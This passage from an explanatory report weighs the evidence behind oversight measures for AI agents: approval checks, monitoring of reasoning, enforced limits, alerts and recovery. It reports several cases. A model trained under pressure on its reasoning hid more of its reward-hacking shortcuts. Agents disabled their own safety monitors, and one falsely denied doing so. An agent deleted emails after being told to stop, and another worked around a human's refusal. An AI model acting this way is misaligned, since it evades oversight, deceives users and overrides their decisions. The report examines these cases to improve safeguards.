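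Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in the experiment, and a check that stops overreach can also block a significant share of necessary actions. In another of Yan's groups, a model selected which actions needed a person's approval. It referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, along with three of the eleven necessary ones. Blocking all ten would have stopped the overreach but left parts of the day's work undone. Because the participants decided instead, 46% of the overreach was approved.

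The evidence supports automated checks for routine actions more strongly than government and regulator guidance does. It doesn't justify removing people from serious decisions, and Anthropic itself still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Monitoring what an agent writes about its reasoning

The six agencies advise organisations to monitor agents' internal reasoning, but Google's experience shows how training can make that less useful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes Google's approach to safety for its Gemini 4 Argon model. The model's safety card, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), includes results from a small training run that was not part of any production model.

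In that run, training put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Google looked for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Shortcut-related words became 61% less frequent during training, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

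Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 888 of them. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, the model would later take 1,260 and mention about 800. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would roughly quadruple, from 112 to about 460, but someone who counted only the mentions would report a 10% improvement.

This was one small run, and the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts at the end, so reading its reasoning remained useful. The result weakens the case for any plan that treats reasoning that shows no misbehaviour as proof of good behaviour. A company that buys an agent usually can't tell how the developer trained the model, so it should ask the supplier whether training penalised what the model wrote.

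### Instructions, enforced limits and alerts

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents, while doing internal coding work, had weakened the systems that monitor them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards but interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely told its user that it had not weakened them.

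OpenAI says this may be a "benign" form of excessive persistence, but it has no satisfying explanation yet. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had also seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off. Outsiders cannot tell how common the behaviour is without knowing how many tasks the agents completed normally.

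A few cases are enough to show that an instruction is a weak limit. Yan describes a safety researcher who told her agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and kept going when she told it to stop. These cases support IMDA's preference for system-level limits, especially its advice to keep logs and stop mechanisms where the agent can't change them. The false denial also supports the six agencies' advice to check an agent's reports against system records.

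Enforced limits can also reduce the number of approvals. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut its permission requests by 84%. That figure doesn't measure harm, and the sandbox protects only if someone configures it correctly. This takes continuing work because each new capability needs its own configuration, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. OpenAI's July incident also showed that isolation can fail.

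A person's refusal needs the same kind of enforcement. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent continued with a different approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach stayed within the intended boundary. If an employee refuses a refund, the shop's software should therefore block the refund whichever tool the agent tries.

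Monitoring helps only if someone acts on the alerts. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, weeks before its models breached Hugging Face, but the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. The incident supports IMDA's advice to decide beforehand what response each alert will trigger, and it weakens the case for simply adding more monitors.

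### Measures that still lack a direct test

Researchers have done some work on rollback. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), people watched pairs of videos of agents trying to repair harm and judged which agent had done better. Such comparisons can help developers build agents that recover well, but they don't measure how often a shop would get a mistaken refund back, or how long it could wait before recovery became impossible.

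Several other measures appear to have no published trials with agents. Phased rollout is the most important of these, because none of the authorities that recommend it has shown which early results predict safe behaviour at the next stage. No one seems to have measured whether reviewers following AEPD's four-eyes principle catch more of an agent's mistakes than a single reviewer does, or whether IMDA's written justifications make reviewers more careful or only slow them down.

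How much delay fail-safe defaults cause is also unknown. If too many customers have to wait for small refunds, a manager may relax the rule or tell staff to approve everything quickly. A useful trial would follow the same team for several months, count both delayed refunds and prevented errors, and plant mistakes to check whether reviewers were still paying attention at the end.
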